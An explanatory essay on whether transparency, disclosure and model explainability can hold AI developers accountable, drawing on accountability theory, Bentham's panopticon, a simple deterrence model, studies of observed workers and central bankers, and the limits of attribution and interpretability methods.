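# The limits of transparency and explainability as checks on power over AI systems

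## How is transparency supposed to limit power over AI?

In AI governance, transparency means that people outside an organisation can get information about its AI systems or about the organisation itself. Disclosure means releasing that information, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Companies publish test results for their models, legislators write disclosure laws, and researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, partly because they believe that outsiders who can see what an AI company does can hold it to account.

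The belief that transparency limits power is much older than computers. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, trace it to the Enlightenment and to a Swedish law of 1766 that let people publish government documents when most other states kept theirs secret. Free-software programmers brought it into computing in the 1980s by arguing that source code should be public. By 2019, transparency was the most common principle in ethics guidelines for AI. However, Aula and Erkkilä point out that people appeal to openness for different purposes: citizens to demand scrutiny, companies to resist regulation in the name of open markets, and developers to build new products faster.

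### What power over an AI system consists of

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They run a large statistical model over huge amounts of data and adjust it until its outputs suit them. Power over an AI system consists of choosing the data, paying for the computing, and deciding what counts as a good output, who may use the model and on what terms, and when to change it or turn it off. This power is separate from understanding the system, so a company can have full control of a model whose workings its own engineers do not understand.

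Decisions about the most capable general-purpose models rest with a few companies, known as frontier developers, and the technology firms that supply them. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the large firms control computing power, cloud services, data, the models themselves, the software around them and the channels through which they reach users. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, attributes the race to build ever larger all-purpose models to choices by powerful people at a few companies. Governments also hold power over AI when they use it on their citizens, but they often depend on a supplier that treats the technical details as a business secret.

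*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes locating this power by identifying who can stop a training run, a deployment or an AI agent that is already running. A right to recommend a stop or ask for a delay does not count. The paper also proposes naming the person who approves a system's release, so that a specific person is accountable if the system is released despite a serious warning and does harm.

Concentrated power is not always abused. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, it is most troubling when the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate the terms, switch provider or obtain a review. Only the first of these problems is mainly a lack of information. A hospital that knows everything about its AI supplier still cannot switch if there is no other supplier.

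### Transparent about what, and to whom?

Information can concern the model, a single decision or the organisation, and each suits different readers.

Transparency about the model covers its design, training data, test results and sometimes its code. Hardly anyone except researchers, auditors and regulators with technical staff can use this material. Aula and Erkkilä think that opening up data sets helps developers improve their systems but gives citizens a poor basis for redress or political action.

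A person whose loan application an AI system has turned down wants transparency about that decision rather than about the system as a whole. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, draw the corresponding technical distinction between a global explanation, which accounts for the whole model, and a local one, which accounts for a specific prediction. A local explanation is naturally meant for the person concerned, and perhaps a lawyer or a judge. Because it draws on personal data, privacy limits who else can see it.

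A Dutch scandal illustrates how little explanations of individual decisions can do alone. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) describes how the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Even a perfect explanation of its own case would have told each family only about the flag on its own file. Detecting the discrimination requires comparing many files, and none of them records the decision to use such a system.

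Transparency about the organisation behind an AI system means information about who made the decisions, what warnings they had, who supplies the computing and who profits. Its readers are regulators, legislators, courts and journalists. Even a rough outline of this information can be hard to get, because AI companies spread across jurisdictions and depend on one another in ways that, as Aula and Erkkilä note, make it difficult for public authorities to identify what they should be regulating.

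Power over AI lies mostly with organisations, so explaining a model leaves much of that power untouched. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that providers who control the data, the access and the terms of service keep that control even if they openly show which variables their models use. People outside still have had no say in whether to adopt the system or which decisions to keep out of its reach. Yet much research goes into explaining models. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) complain that most of these explanations are too technical for lay people, cover only the model's internals, and give people no way to change anything.

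Not everyone who receives the same information can understand it, either. In *Transparency is not binary*, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson defines transparency as the extent to which a population can understand a system, so a system may be transparent to experts but opaque to everyone else. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that an organisation could share all its documentation, procedures and code and still achieve nothing if the relevant audience cannot follow them, and that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Both papers use "transparency" to mean more than availability. Keeping availability and understanding separate is clearer, because they fail for different reasons.

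### From disclosure to consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability in its modern sense, in which authorities account to citizens. An actor is accountable to a forum when the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The paper also describes an earlier form, in which subjects accounted to the king. In 1085 William I of England ordered landholders to render a count of what they possessed, and his agents listed it in the Domesday Books.

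The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a single journalist. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives AI examples ranging from a manager who reviews developers' work to regulators who audit a company and stakeholder groups that publicise their own audits. Bovens sets conditions that rule out much of what companies call accountability. The actor must feel obliged to give the account, rather than free to choose what to tell. The account must go to a specific forum, which excludes propaganda and general announcements to the public, and the forum must be able to respond.

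Consequences can be informal. Bad publicity over allegations of nepotism ruined the public image and career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner. The forum also does not have to impose consequences itself. An ombudsman usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but parliament can press the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens insists that some consequence be possible, even if it never comes, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information.

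*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, adopts this scheme and also makes explicit the standards by which the forum judges. For example, a regulator who learns that a model failed 3 per cent of its safety tests needs some idea of what failure rate is acceptable.

These elements form an accountability chain of disclosure, understanding, questioning, judgement and consequence, in that order. Bovens does not list understanding as a separate stage, presumably because a parliament can usually follow what a minister tells it, but nobody can assume that overseers will understand what they are told about an AI model. A complete chain works partly in advance, because actors who expect a bad verdict tend to adjust their policies beforehand. *Can AI be Accountable?* describes how sanctions or rewards after the verdict can lead the responsible party to update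 the system.

Exposure alone may have some effect. Bovens mentions that Dutch and British school inspectors put their reports online, and that head teachers increasingly feel obliged to account for themselves even though there is little evidence that many parents act on the reports. Jeremy Bentham hoped for something similar from the panopticon, his design for a building whose inmates never know when someone is watching. But head teachers who feel watched still decide for themselves how to respond, and no forum has questioned them or judged their conduct.

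In 2007, the political scientist Jonathan Fox asked which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) summarises his answer as two distinctions. Fuzzy transparency provides information that turns out to be unreliable or does not reveal how an institution behaves in practice. Clear transparency provides reliable information about the institution's performance and who is responsible for what. Soft accountability requires the institution to answer for its actions, and hard accountability adds the power to sanction it and demand compensation.

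A frontier AI developer might publish a safety framework, a statement of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. The transparency is fuzzy if the framework contains no recognisable commitments, and clear if it gives test results, thresholds and the names of the people who decide. Even clear transparency is only the first step towards accountability, because publishing a detailed framework does not create a regulator. Accountability is soft if a regulator can only require the developer to answer questions, and hard if it can also fine the company or block a release.

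A working forum then has to find the right actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that its conduct comes out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or every member equally, or each person according to their contribution. Treating the organisation as one actor is easiest, because the forum need not work out who did what. Judging each person by their contribution is fairest but demands the most information. *Who Can Say No?* calls for a named person behind each risky deployment, in an attempt to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

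### Three sources of opacity

Disclosure does not always enable overseers to understand an AI system. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why algorithms are opaque to outsiders, which call for quite different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle to transparency. A company or state withholds information about how its AI system works, either to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. A disclosure law can require it to release that information.

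Technical illiteracy still limits scrutiny after disclosure, since most people cannot read code or judge a statistical test. Education helps to a degree, as do experts who examine systems on other people's behalf. Larsson and colleagues warn that calls for "AI literacy" can shift scrutiny onto individual users, who must then educate themselves about every system they encounter, while the companies carry on as before.

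Complexity is the hardest obstacle to overcome. A machine-learning model uses mathematical procedures on a scale that does not match how people reason about meaning, so even a trained reader with full access may not find out why it gave a particular answer. Reading the code is of limited help. Drawing on earlier research, Kemper and Kolkman explain that code seldom contains discriminatory rules, because discrimination can emerge from the learning process without any programmer writing it in.

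Legislators can force a company to disclose a secret, but they can't make a complex model simple by law. They could, however, forbid its use for some decisions until somebody can explain it.

### Ten ways the chain can break

Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Sorting them by the link each one breaks gives a better idea of where the problems are.

Three of the limitations concern disclosure itself. First, it can do harm by invading privacy or exposing vulnerable groups to people who wish them ill. Companies make a commercial version of this argument when they invoke trade secrets. Second, it can be wrongly framed as a choice between total secrecy and total openness. Ananny and Crawford contrast WikiLeaks, which released a whole database of Afghan war logs and redacted some of it only when its journalistic partners insisted, with Edward Snowden, who gave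 his surveillance documents to journalists he trusted and let them choose what to publish. Selective disclosure partly answers the worry about harm, since a regulator can read material that should not be public. Third, professionals guard their expertise, showing enough to establish their authority and withholding the rest. Some industries also exploit openness, as tobacco and drug companies did when they used public data to manufacture doubt about the effects of their products.

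Four more problems can keep disclosure from producing understanding. An organisation can hide important information among irrelevant material, as when a firm answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. People also learn how a system behaves largely by interacting with it, rather than by seeing inside it. On that view, a regulator would learn more by experimenting with a working copy of a model than by reading a long document about it. A third problem is technical. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access could not say precisely where the fault lay. Finally, systems change, so code, training data and test results published in March may describe a system that no longer exists in June. Better records can ease this last problem, and *Accountability Capture* (2025) treats record-keeping, including technical logs, as a way to give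 forums the accounts they need.

Much transparency policy assumes that individuals will seek out information, interpret it, compare systems and then choose well. Ananny and Crawford call this a persistent fiction, and add that people also need ways to debate what they see. They also find little solid research showing that transparency produces trust. People may not believe what a company discloses. Bryson wonders how companies such as Facebook or Huawei could be transparent when almost nobody would believe them. She observes that Facebook has partly managed it among academics by hiring or funding outspoken researchers who show all their work and data. The work is credible because outside colleagues check it with extra care and could expose the company if it misled them.

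The tenth limitation is that transparency can be disconnected from power. Exposure works through shame or sanctions, and some organisations are vulnerable to neither. Data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, have so far resisted calls to open them up. If a bad practice continues after everyone can see it, people may become more cynical and the practice may even become more common.

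Seven of the ten problems therefore arise after the information has been released, which is strong reason not to rely on disclosure alone. It is weaker evidence that disclosure is futile, because Ananny and Crawford argue from history and selected cases. They establish that disclosure can fail in all these ways, but not how often it does. Several of the problems also look fixable, through logs or restricted access for regulators. The disconnection from power is different, because a company cannot give a forum authority it lacks by improving what it publishes.

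### The case for seeing anyway

Defenders of transparency accept most of this but draw a different conclusion. Busuioc and colleagues argue that transparency only reveals what was hidden, and that critics blame it for what other institutions fail to do. If parliaments, courts and regulators do nothing with the information, accountability has failed, and the remedy is to strengthen those institutions. Busuioc and colleagues worry more about policy-makers accepting explanations in place of disclosure. An organisation that explains itself chooses what to say and how to say it, and outsiders cannot check its account against the documents. Their example is the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw information while maintaining that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it.

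They respond to the problem of technical illiteracy by arguing that the public does not have to read everything. Journalists, academics and campaign groups can read on its behalf and alert a parliament that has the authority to intervene. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, relies on much the same division of labour. It grants that transparency guarantees neither accountability nor redress, and it takes seriously the charge of transparency washing, the use of disclosure to look accountable while avoiding limits on conduct. It still favours public disclosure because governments, media, civil society and researchers can then work on the same material. Disclosure need not be expensive, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use. *Accountability of Generative AI* (2025) similarly argues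 that methods for interpreting and explaining models do not amount to accountability but can contribute to it.

Transparency does not always require disclosure by the company, because outsiders can learn a good deal by testing a system themselves. In 2015 Amit Datta and colleagues used simulated browser profiles to show, without Google's help, that Google displayed advertisements for highly paid jobs to men more often than to women. Such audits are a serious alternative to disclosure for systems that anyone can use. However, they cannot uncover an unreleased model, a warning that a manager overruled, or the name of the person who approved a decision. These facts bear most directly on who holds power over AI and how they use it, and unless they leak, someone inside the company has to disclose them.

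The Dutch benefits scandal shows how oversight can fail when information about a system is unavailable. The Netherlands had courts, a parliament and an ombudsman throughout, but they probably could not have asked useful questions about inputs that even the officials in charge could not retrieve.

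## Does being watched discipline those in power?

Bentham's panopticon is still the usual starting point for asking whether watching people controls them. It began as a way of managing workers. According to The Fortnightly Review, Jeremy Bentham took the idea from his brother Samuel, who was trying to apply an inspection principle to factories on Prince Potemkin's estates in the Russian Empire. Bentham set it out in *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, a series of letters from Russia in 1787, and recommended it for prisons, workhouses, factories, hospitals and schools. He then spent years trying to build a panopticon prison in Britain, until the government turned him down.

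### How the panopticon works

In Bentham's design, the prisoners' cells form a ring around the inspector's lodge. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an iron grating on the inner side, so daylight shining through the cell lets the inspector see the prisoner. Walls between the cells stop the prisoners from seeing one another. Blinds cover the lodge's windows, and partitions inside it block any light that might show whether someone is there. A narrow tin tube runs from each cell to the lodge, so the inspector can speak quietly to one prisoner without the others learning that he is busy.

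Bentham thought the inspector should ideally watch every prisoner all the time. Since that is impossible, he proposed instead that each prisoner should always have reason to believe the inspector was watching, and never be able to check.

Bentham thought the inspector's lodge had to be occupied, because prisoners would test whether anyone was watching. He expected a prisoner to try a small offence, then a bigger one if nothing happened, and soon to be able to tell loose inspection from strict. He therefore wanted each prisoner to be under actual observation for as much of the time as possible. He proposed housing the inspector's whole family in the lodge. With nothing else to look at, he reasoned, they would watch the prisoners for entertainment, and the prison would get several inspectors for one salary.

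Watching also had to have consequences, though these involved less punishment than one might expect. Bentham wanted to hand the prison to a contractor who would run it for profit, and he was reluctant to let this man beat the prisoners or punish them in any other way. If the contractor had to have this power, Bentham wanted him to record each use in a book, and perhaps call witnesses. Bentham relied on food instead. A prisoner who refused to work got bad bread and water, while one who worked could earn meat and beer. He was harder on the staff. The head keeper could see from the lodge whether his subordinates did their duty, and Bentham thought he should punish any lapse severely because the building made that duty so easy.

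To keep watch on the head keeper himself, Bentham proposed to open the prison to anyone who cared to come, and called the public "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". It did not matter to him whether visitors came to see a relative or out of curiosity, because either way they would see the whole prison at once from the lodge. A magistrate inspecting an ordinary prison of nine hundred cells had to open them one at a time, which gave the staff time to tidy the worst of the remaining cells and coach the inmates.

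Bentham would also have required the contractor to publish his accounts and the full history of his management on oath, and to submit to cross-examination about them at any time. Bentham expected him to be truthful, partly because lying would be perjury. The contractor would also hold the post for life unless someone proved misconduct against him, so he would have no reason to hide his profitable methods from rivals.

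Bentham's *Constitutional Code*, which he drafted in the 1820s, would have required ministers and officials to work in public and on the record. Their audience would be what he called the Public Opinion Tribunal, meaning everyone who took an interest in their conduct. This tribunal could ruin reputations but not impose legal penalties, and the Code also gave voters the power to remove officials.

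### Who is in the tower?

The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon famous again in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), where he used it as a model of how modern institutions control people. He argued that people who know they are visible, but cannot tell when anyone is looking, start to enforce the rules on themselves, so the institution no longer needs chains and heavy locks.

It isn't clear that even individuals reliably police themselves because someone might be watching. If companies did, transparency would be an easy way to govern AI, because it would hardly matter how often outsiders looked. Yar, in *Panoptic Power and the Pathologisation of Vision*, questions the assumption that visible people are vulnerable and therefore controlled. Boyne (2000) counts the failure to produce reliably docile people among the arguments against the panopticon model, although he would keep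 it as an ideal type, a simplified case to compare real ones against. Bentham's own prisoner, who tries small offences to find out how strict the inspection is, is estimating his chances of being caught and has not absorbed the rules.

Foucault was also describing the few watching the many, whereas holding AI companies to account requires the many to watch the few. The Norwegian sociologist Mathiesen pointed out in *The Viewer Society* (1997) that this happens too. Mass media, above all television, let hundreds of millions of people watch a small number of others, an arrangement he called the synopticon. In his account, the synopticon adds to the panopticon's control rather than making the few accountable, because viewers admire the people on the screen and learn self-control from what they watch. ReviseSociology's *Synoptic Surveillance* (2016), a page for students, warns that most revision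 summaries get Mathiesen wrong on this point.

The head of an AI company who gives interviews and presents new models on stage is visible in Mathiesen's sense. The audience sees what he chooses to show, and watching him gives it no say over anything. Others see more power in the audience. John Fiske called the football stadium a "reverse panopticon" because the fans sit around the edge and watch the players in the middle (cited in Elmer 2003). Doyle (2011), in *Revisiting the synopticon*, objects that Mathiesen treats the media as a tool of the powerful and neglects resistance, alternative media and the internet. This objection seems right, up to a point. People who watch a product launch online can post their own tests an hour later.

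Two other writers have proposed making surveillance mutual. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the footage, while in the other, any resident can see it and can also watch the officers at police headquarters. Brin doubts that anyone can keep the cameras out, so he would rather let everyone see the footage. Steve Mann, an engineer who builds wearable cameras, popularised the word "sousveillance" for watching from below, and practised it by filming the staff of shops that were filming him.

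Mutual watching works best when both sides can see about equally well, but an AI company can see far more than its users can. A company that runs a chatbot can store conversations, compare them across millions of users, and test how people react when it changes the system. Users see only their own conversations and whatever the company chooses to publish. They cannot tell whether anyone at the company reads what they type, or whether the model has changed since yesterday. In Bentham's terms, the company is in the lodge, behind the blinds, and the users are in the cells, mostly unable to see one another.

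In *Making Transparency Transparent*, the management scholar Bernstein reviews research on observation in organisations. He finds that the focus of observation has shifted from the organisation's results to the detailed activities of individuals, and that technology, which people used to observe, is now used to observe them.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse the imbalance with a standard idea from economics. An agent acts on behalf of a principal but has interests of its own and knows things the principal does not. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and whoever builds or deploys a decision-making algorithm as its agent. Private firms count as agents too, because laws on discrimination and consumer protection give them duties to the public when they hire, lend or let housing.

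Such an agent may choose a cheap design whose errors harm other people, and may then keep the design secret so that nobody finds out. Cofone and Strandburg accept that the usual reasons for secrecy, protecting trade secrets and preventing gaming, are sometimes sound. But they don't think anyone should take these reasons on trust, because a company with something to hide would give the same ones.

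Replacing human judgement with an algorithm does not remove bias. Amazon built a program to screen job applications and trained it on its past hiring decisions, which had favoured men. The bias moved from the recruiters to the people who designed the program.

The comparison with principals and agents is a little strained, however. Unlike an ordinary principal, who picks the agent and can stop paying, the public did not choose the frontier developers and cannot dismiss them directly, so it depends on somebody else to penalize them.

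### When does disclosure deter a breach?

Suppose that a company stands to gain an amount G by breaking a rule, perhaps by skipping a safety test that the law requires. It pays a penalty F only if every link in the accountability chain holds. Let q be the chance that the breach comes to light, c the chance that a forum with this information understands it, and s the chance that a forum that understands it goes on to act. The chance that all of this happens is q × c × s, so the expected penalty is that product times F. A company that cares only about money complies when

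q × c × s × F > G.

The economist Gary Becker applied this kind of reasoning to crime in 1968. The version here splits his single probability of conviction into the steps that matter for disclosure. With a penalty of $1 million and some made-up probabilities, it works out like this:

| Case | q | c | s | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $45,000 |
| Every breach comes to light | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $50,000 |
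| The forum always understands | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | $90,000 |
| The forum acts half the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $225,000 |

A company that could make $100,000 from the breach would go ahead even if every breach came to light. It would also go ahead if the forum always understood what it read but still seldom acted. Raising s to 0.5 would deter the company. A larger fine would too, but at the starting probabilities it would have to be more than $2.2 million.

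Complete disclosure does little in this example because q was already 0.9. For a secretive company with q at 0.05, the expected penalty is only $2,500, and a law that raised q to 0.9 would multiply it by eighteen. The condition therefore favours raising whichever probability has the most room to rise, allowing for the difficulty and expense of raising it, rather than always favouring enforcement over disclosure. In the Dutch benefits scandal, q probably had the most room to rise.

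The probabilities also affect one another. Suppose a company discloses everything by publishing thousands of pages, and c drops from 0.5 to 0.4 as a result. The expected penalty is then $40,000, less than when one breach in ten stayed secret.

Mistakes by the forum also weaken deterrence. A company is deterred by the difference between the penalty it expects if it breaks the rule and the penalty it expects if it obeys. If a regulator mistakenly fines compliant companies often enough that each expects to pay $15,000, a breach raises the expected penalty by only $30,000, rather than $45,000.

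The penalty F includes more than fines. Customers may leave, employees may resign and investors may sell, all without a regulator's permission. This is the best reason to think that disclosure can discipline a company without an official forum, though it depends on customers having alternatives.

But the person who decides on the breach may not bear the penalty, F, at all. A manager who earns a bonus for releasing a model on time may have changed jobs before the shareholders pay the fine. Legislators can set large penalties by statute, but companies will judge s, the likelihood of being punished, by what happens to companies that break the law, much as Bentham's prisoner did.

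### What people do when someone is watching

People who know they are being watched change more than whether they break the rule, and some of those changes defeat the purpose of watching them. The deterrence condition covers only a watched organisation's decision about whether to break the rule.

Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) reports on a factory in southern China that was then the second largest mobile-phone plant in the world. Managers had a clear view across floors the length of several football fields. Coloured hats showed each person's job, and computers reported each line's output as it happened. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the assembly lines and used their breaks to record what they saw. Only three senior managers knew who they were.

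The other workers promptly taught the students two ways of doing the job. They used the official method when a manager or customer was in sight and a quicker one the rest of the time. One student estimated that the workers' way of sticking on bar codes was at least four times as fast as doing them one by one. As a result, lines slowed down when managers supervised them. The open floor helped the workers hide what they were doing, because they could see the managers' hats from far away. The official figures were also unreliable. One student noticed that the man who filled in the hourly output board always wrote 240, apparently without looking at the count.

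The workers were hiding improvements rather than laziness. They earned a flat rate per shift, so working faster brought no extra pay. But explaining an improvement to managers took time and required data they did not have, and doing things differently could get them into trouble.

Bernstein then ran an experiment. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but changed his mind after engineers hung a curtain between two of them and a worker said everyone would get much more done if it went all the way round. He picked two of about sixteen lines at random and curtained them off for five months. Their average output rose about 11 per cent, from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while the other lines stayed at 218 or 219. It is unlikely that the workers produced more simply because they knew they were in a study. The night shift thought the curtains were for something the day shift was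 doing, and night output rose the most.

Behind the curtain, workers swapped tasks to clear bottlenecks and tried out ideas before having to defend them. They also stopped wasting effort on performing for observers.

This result comes from two curtained lines in one factory, and what the workers hid was mostly good for their employer, unlike a failed safety test that a company hides from a regulator. Computers also kept counting the output for management, and the line leader still opened the curtain for serious faults. The experiment is therefore evidence against watching people's every movement, but not against measuring what they produce. A group under observation learns what the inspector wants to see and stages it, and that finding probably does carry over to AI.

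Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, uses a mathematical model to show why it matters whether the watcher sees actions or results. An expert chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The right choice matches the state of the world, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expert cannot see the state but receives a private signal about it, and he wants only to look able. Half of all experts are good and half are bad, and nobody, including the expert himself, knows which kind he is. In Prat's main example, a good expert's signal is always right when the state is 1 but is noise when the state is 0, while a bad expert's signal is always noise.

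If the employer sees only whether the choice turned out right, the expert does best by being right as often as possible, so he follows his signal. When the state is 1, good experts are right every time and bad ones half the time, for an average of 3/4. When the state is 0, both types are right half the time. Overall, the expert makes the right choice 5/8 of the time.

If the employer can also see the action, experts stop following their signals. Good experts receive signal 1 more often than bad ones do, so an expert who received it is good with probability 3/5, against 1/3 for one who received signal 0. If experts followed their signals, choosing 0 would reveal that they had received the less flattering one. If the state then turned out to be 1, an expert who had chosen 0 would be exposed as bad, while one who had chosen 1 would be good with probability 2/3. If the state turned out to be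 0, the two would look equally able. Choosing 1 is therefore never worse for an expert's reputation and may be much better, so experts make the same choice whatever signal they receive. They are right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about who is good.

This only happens when one signal is much stronger evidence of high ability than the other. If a good expert's signal were right at least three-quarters of the time when the state is 0, he would be willing to follow it, and the employer would gain from seeing his actions. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that seeing results can also be harmful when one kind of mistake does much more damage than the other. For example, if nineteen models in twenty are harmless, a tester who wants to be right as often as possible may call a doubtful one safe, even though the public would much prefer a false alarm.

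Prat also finds that letting the employer see actions does less harm when she is likely to see results too, because fear of a visible failure keeps experts from conforming. Regulators of severe AI risks are in nearly the opposite position. They can see which tests a developer ran and which safety framework it adopted, but everyone hopes never to see the disaster that would prove the choice wrong. The developer therefore has a reason to run the tests that other developers run, even if its own engineers suspect that a different one would reveal more. However, the main thing that disclosure of conduct should catch is plain rule-breaking, such as skipping a test to save money, and Prat's model leaves that out.

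*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) offers some evidence on how being watched affects people with real power, in this case the committee that sets US interest rates. Members had believed that the tapes of their meetings were not kept after the minutes were ready. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them all after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen and colleagues used software that sorts text by topic to compare meetings before and after the change, paying particular attention to newer members, who have more need to prove themselves.

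Once newer members knew that the public would read the transcripts, they used more figures and covered more topics when discussing the state of the economy, which they could prepare for. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, these members interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and dissented less. So they worked harder but also conformed more. Even so, their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up their topics more than before. Hansen and colleagues infer that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

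That is evidence that watching can improve conduct through reputation alone, since central bankers face no fines for poor contributions. The evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns influence over what colleagues talk about, not whether decisions improved. The members also spoke under their own names to economists and financiers who could follow the argument, so c in the deterrence condition was close to one.

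### Prisoners, workers and companies

Companies differ from prisoners in ways that mostly weaken the effect of watching them. A prisoner cannot change what his guards can see, but a company largely decides which records to keep and what to put in writing, and it can do its most sensitive work on models that nobody outside has used. Companies can also act together, which Bentham's prison design was meant to prevent by separating the prisoners. They form trade associations and lobby the legislators who write the disclosure rules.

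A company also has no single mind that could feel watched. Individual employees may well police themselves in the way Foucault described, but this is not always useful. An engineer who knows that a court could read her emails may simply write fewer of them.

A government that relies on an AI supplier cannot dismiss it the way a manager can dismiss a factory worker, nor can it inspect the supplier's work as easily as the managers in Bernstein's study could have pulled back the curtain.

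Outside auditors are also worse placed than Bentham's inspector, who lived in the lodge and could see everything from there. They are more like the magistrate with his nine hundred cells, which is one argument for placing inspectors inside companies.

In Bentham's scheme, the contractor most resembles an AI company. He runs the institution for profit, has wide discretion over people who depend on him, and knows far more about it than the public does. Bentham did not expect visitors' scrutiny alone to restrain him. He assumed the contractor would starve prisoners who could not pay their way, so the rules would guarantee them bread, which anyone could weigh at the baker's.

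He also proposed charging the contractor for deaths. In a prison of 300 people, where one in twenty might die in a year, the contractor would receive £10 for each of the fifteen expected deaths and pay back £10 for every prisoner who actually died. Nobody would have to judge how well the contractor had looked after the prisoners. A death is hard to hide and easy to understand, and the charge follows automatically, so q, c and s are all close to one. Little of the harm an AI system might do is as easy to count or to trace to the company responsible.

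## Can experts explain what an AI system is doing?

In the deterrence condition, c is the chance that a forum understands what it has learned. A regulator can raise c by hiring machine learning experts, but only as far as those experts can work out what a model is doing. As of late 2026, they can often answer narrow questions about a model, but nobody can fully explain how a frontier model arrives at its answers, not even the engineers who trained it.

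To explain an AI system's output, experts can measure which parts of the input affected it, examine what happened inside the model, or read what the model wrote about its own reasoning.

### What publishing the weights provides

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. To produce each word, the model converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers, each of which combines them with its own weights. The intermediate results are called activations. When a company publishes the weights, outsiders can run the model on their own computers, record every activation and change any weight.

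An outsider can reproduce every step of a model's calculation and still not know what it means. No single weight stands for a rule such as "refuse applicants from this district", because a weight's effect depends on the activations it multiplies and on what the later layers do. Anthropic has full access to its Claude models, yet its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

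The weights also leave out the data that shaped them, the instructions a company adds in its own product, and whatever monitoring it runs.

Even a full causal account might not satisfy the person affected. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, points out that someone who asks why a bank refused her a credit card usually wants a justification rather than a list of causes. An expert who traced the refusal through every layer of the system would know how it produced its output, but not whether the bank was right to rely on that output. Müller therefore wants the people who use an AI system, rather than the system itself, to be able to explain the decisions they base on it.

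### Which inputs affected the output?

Attribution methods score each part of the input for its influence on the output. The scores are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has answered. The simplest method removes one piece of the input at a time, such as a word or a patch of a photograph, and measures how much the output changes.

One way to measure how much an input mattered is to remove it and see whether the decision changes. This fails when either of two inputs is enough to produce the decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has been in their job for less than a year, and an applicant has both problems. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still leads to a refusal. Both inputs therefore get a score of zero, even though each was enough to get the applicant refused.

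A popular fix uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The method starts with an applicant who has neither problem, adds the problems one at a time in every possible order, and credits each problem with the average change it causes. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. Whichever problem is added first triggers the refusal, so each problem scores 1 in one order and 0 in the other, for an average of 1/2.

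A second lender's model refuses only people with both problems. The problem that comes second triggers the refusal, so each problem's average is again 1/2. The two lenders' explanations are identical, but the applicant needs different advice. At the second lender she could get the loan by fixing either problem, while at the first she would have to fix both.

The same refusal also gets different scores depending on whether the applicant is compared with an average applicant or one with a spotless record, which gives an organisation some room to pick the explanation it prefers. When an AI agent has worked for hours, much of its input is text it wrote earlier, so attributing its last action to that text mostly leaves open why the agent wrote it.

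Attribution works better for a direct question about one input. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would have treated a man differently can change the entry for sex and run the model again. The auditor also has to test other entries that correlate with sex, such as occupation.

### What happens inside the model?

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations. They look for the text or images that activate a particular neuron (a unit that computes a single number). They also try to trace circuits, groups of connected units that carry out a task together. They can then test an explanation by switching a unit off and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

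For years, individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the network's activations into more features than there were neurons, hoping that each feature would have one meaning.

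Many of the features were readable, but the autoencoders lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction would usually make the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means doing this at several layers, which could reduce performance further. An explanation built from these features therefore described a considerably worse model than the one people were using.

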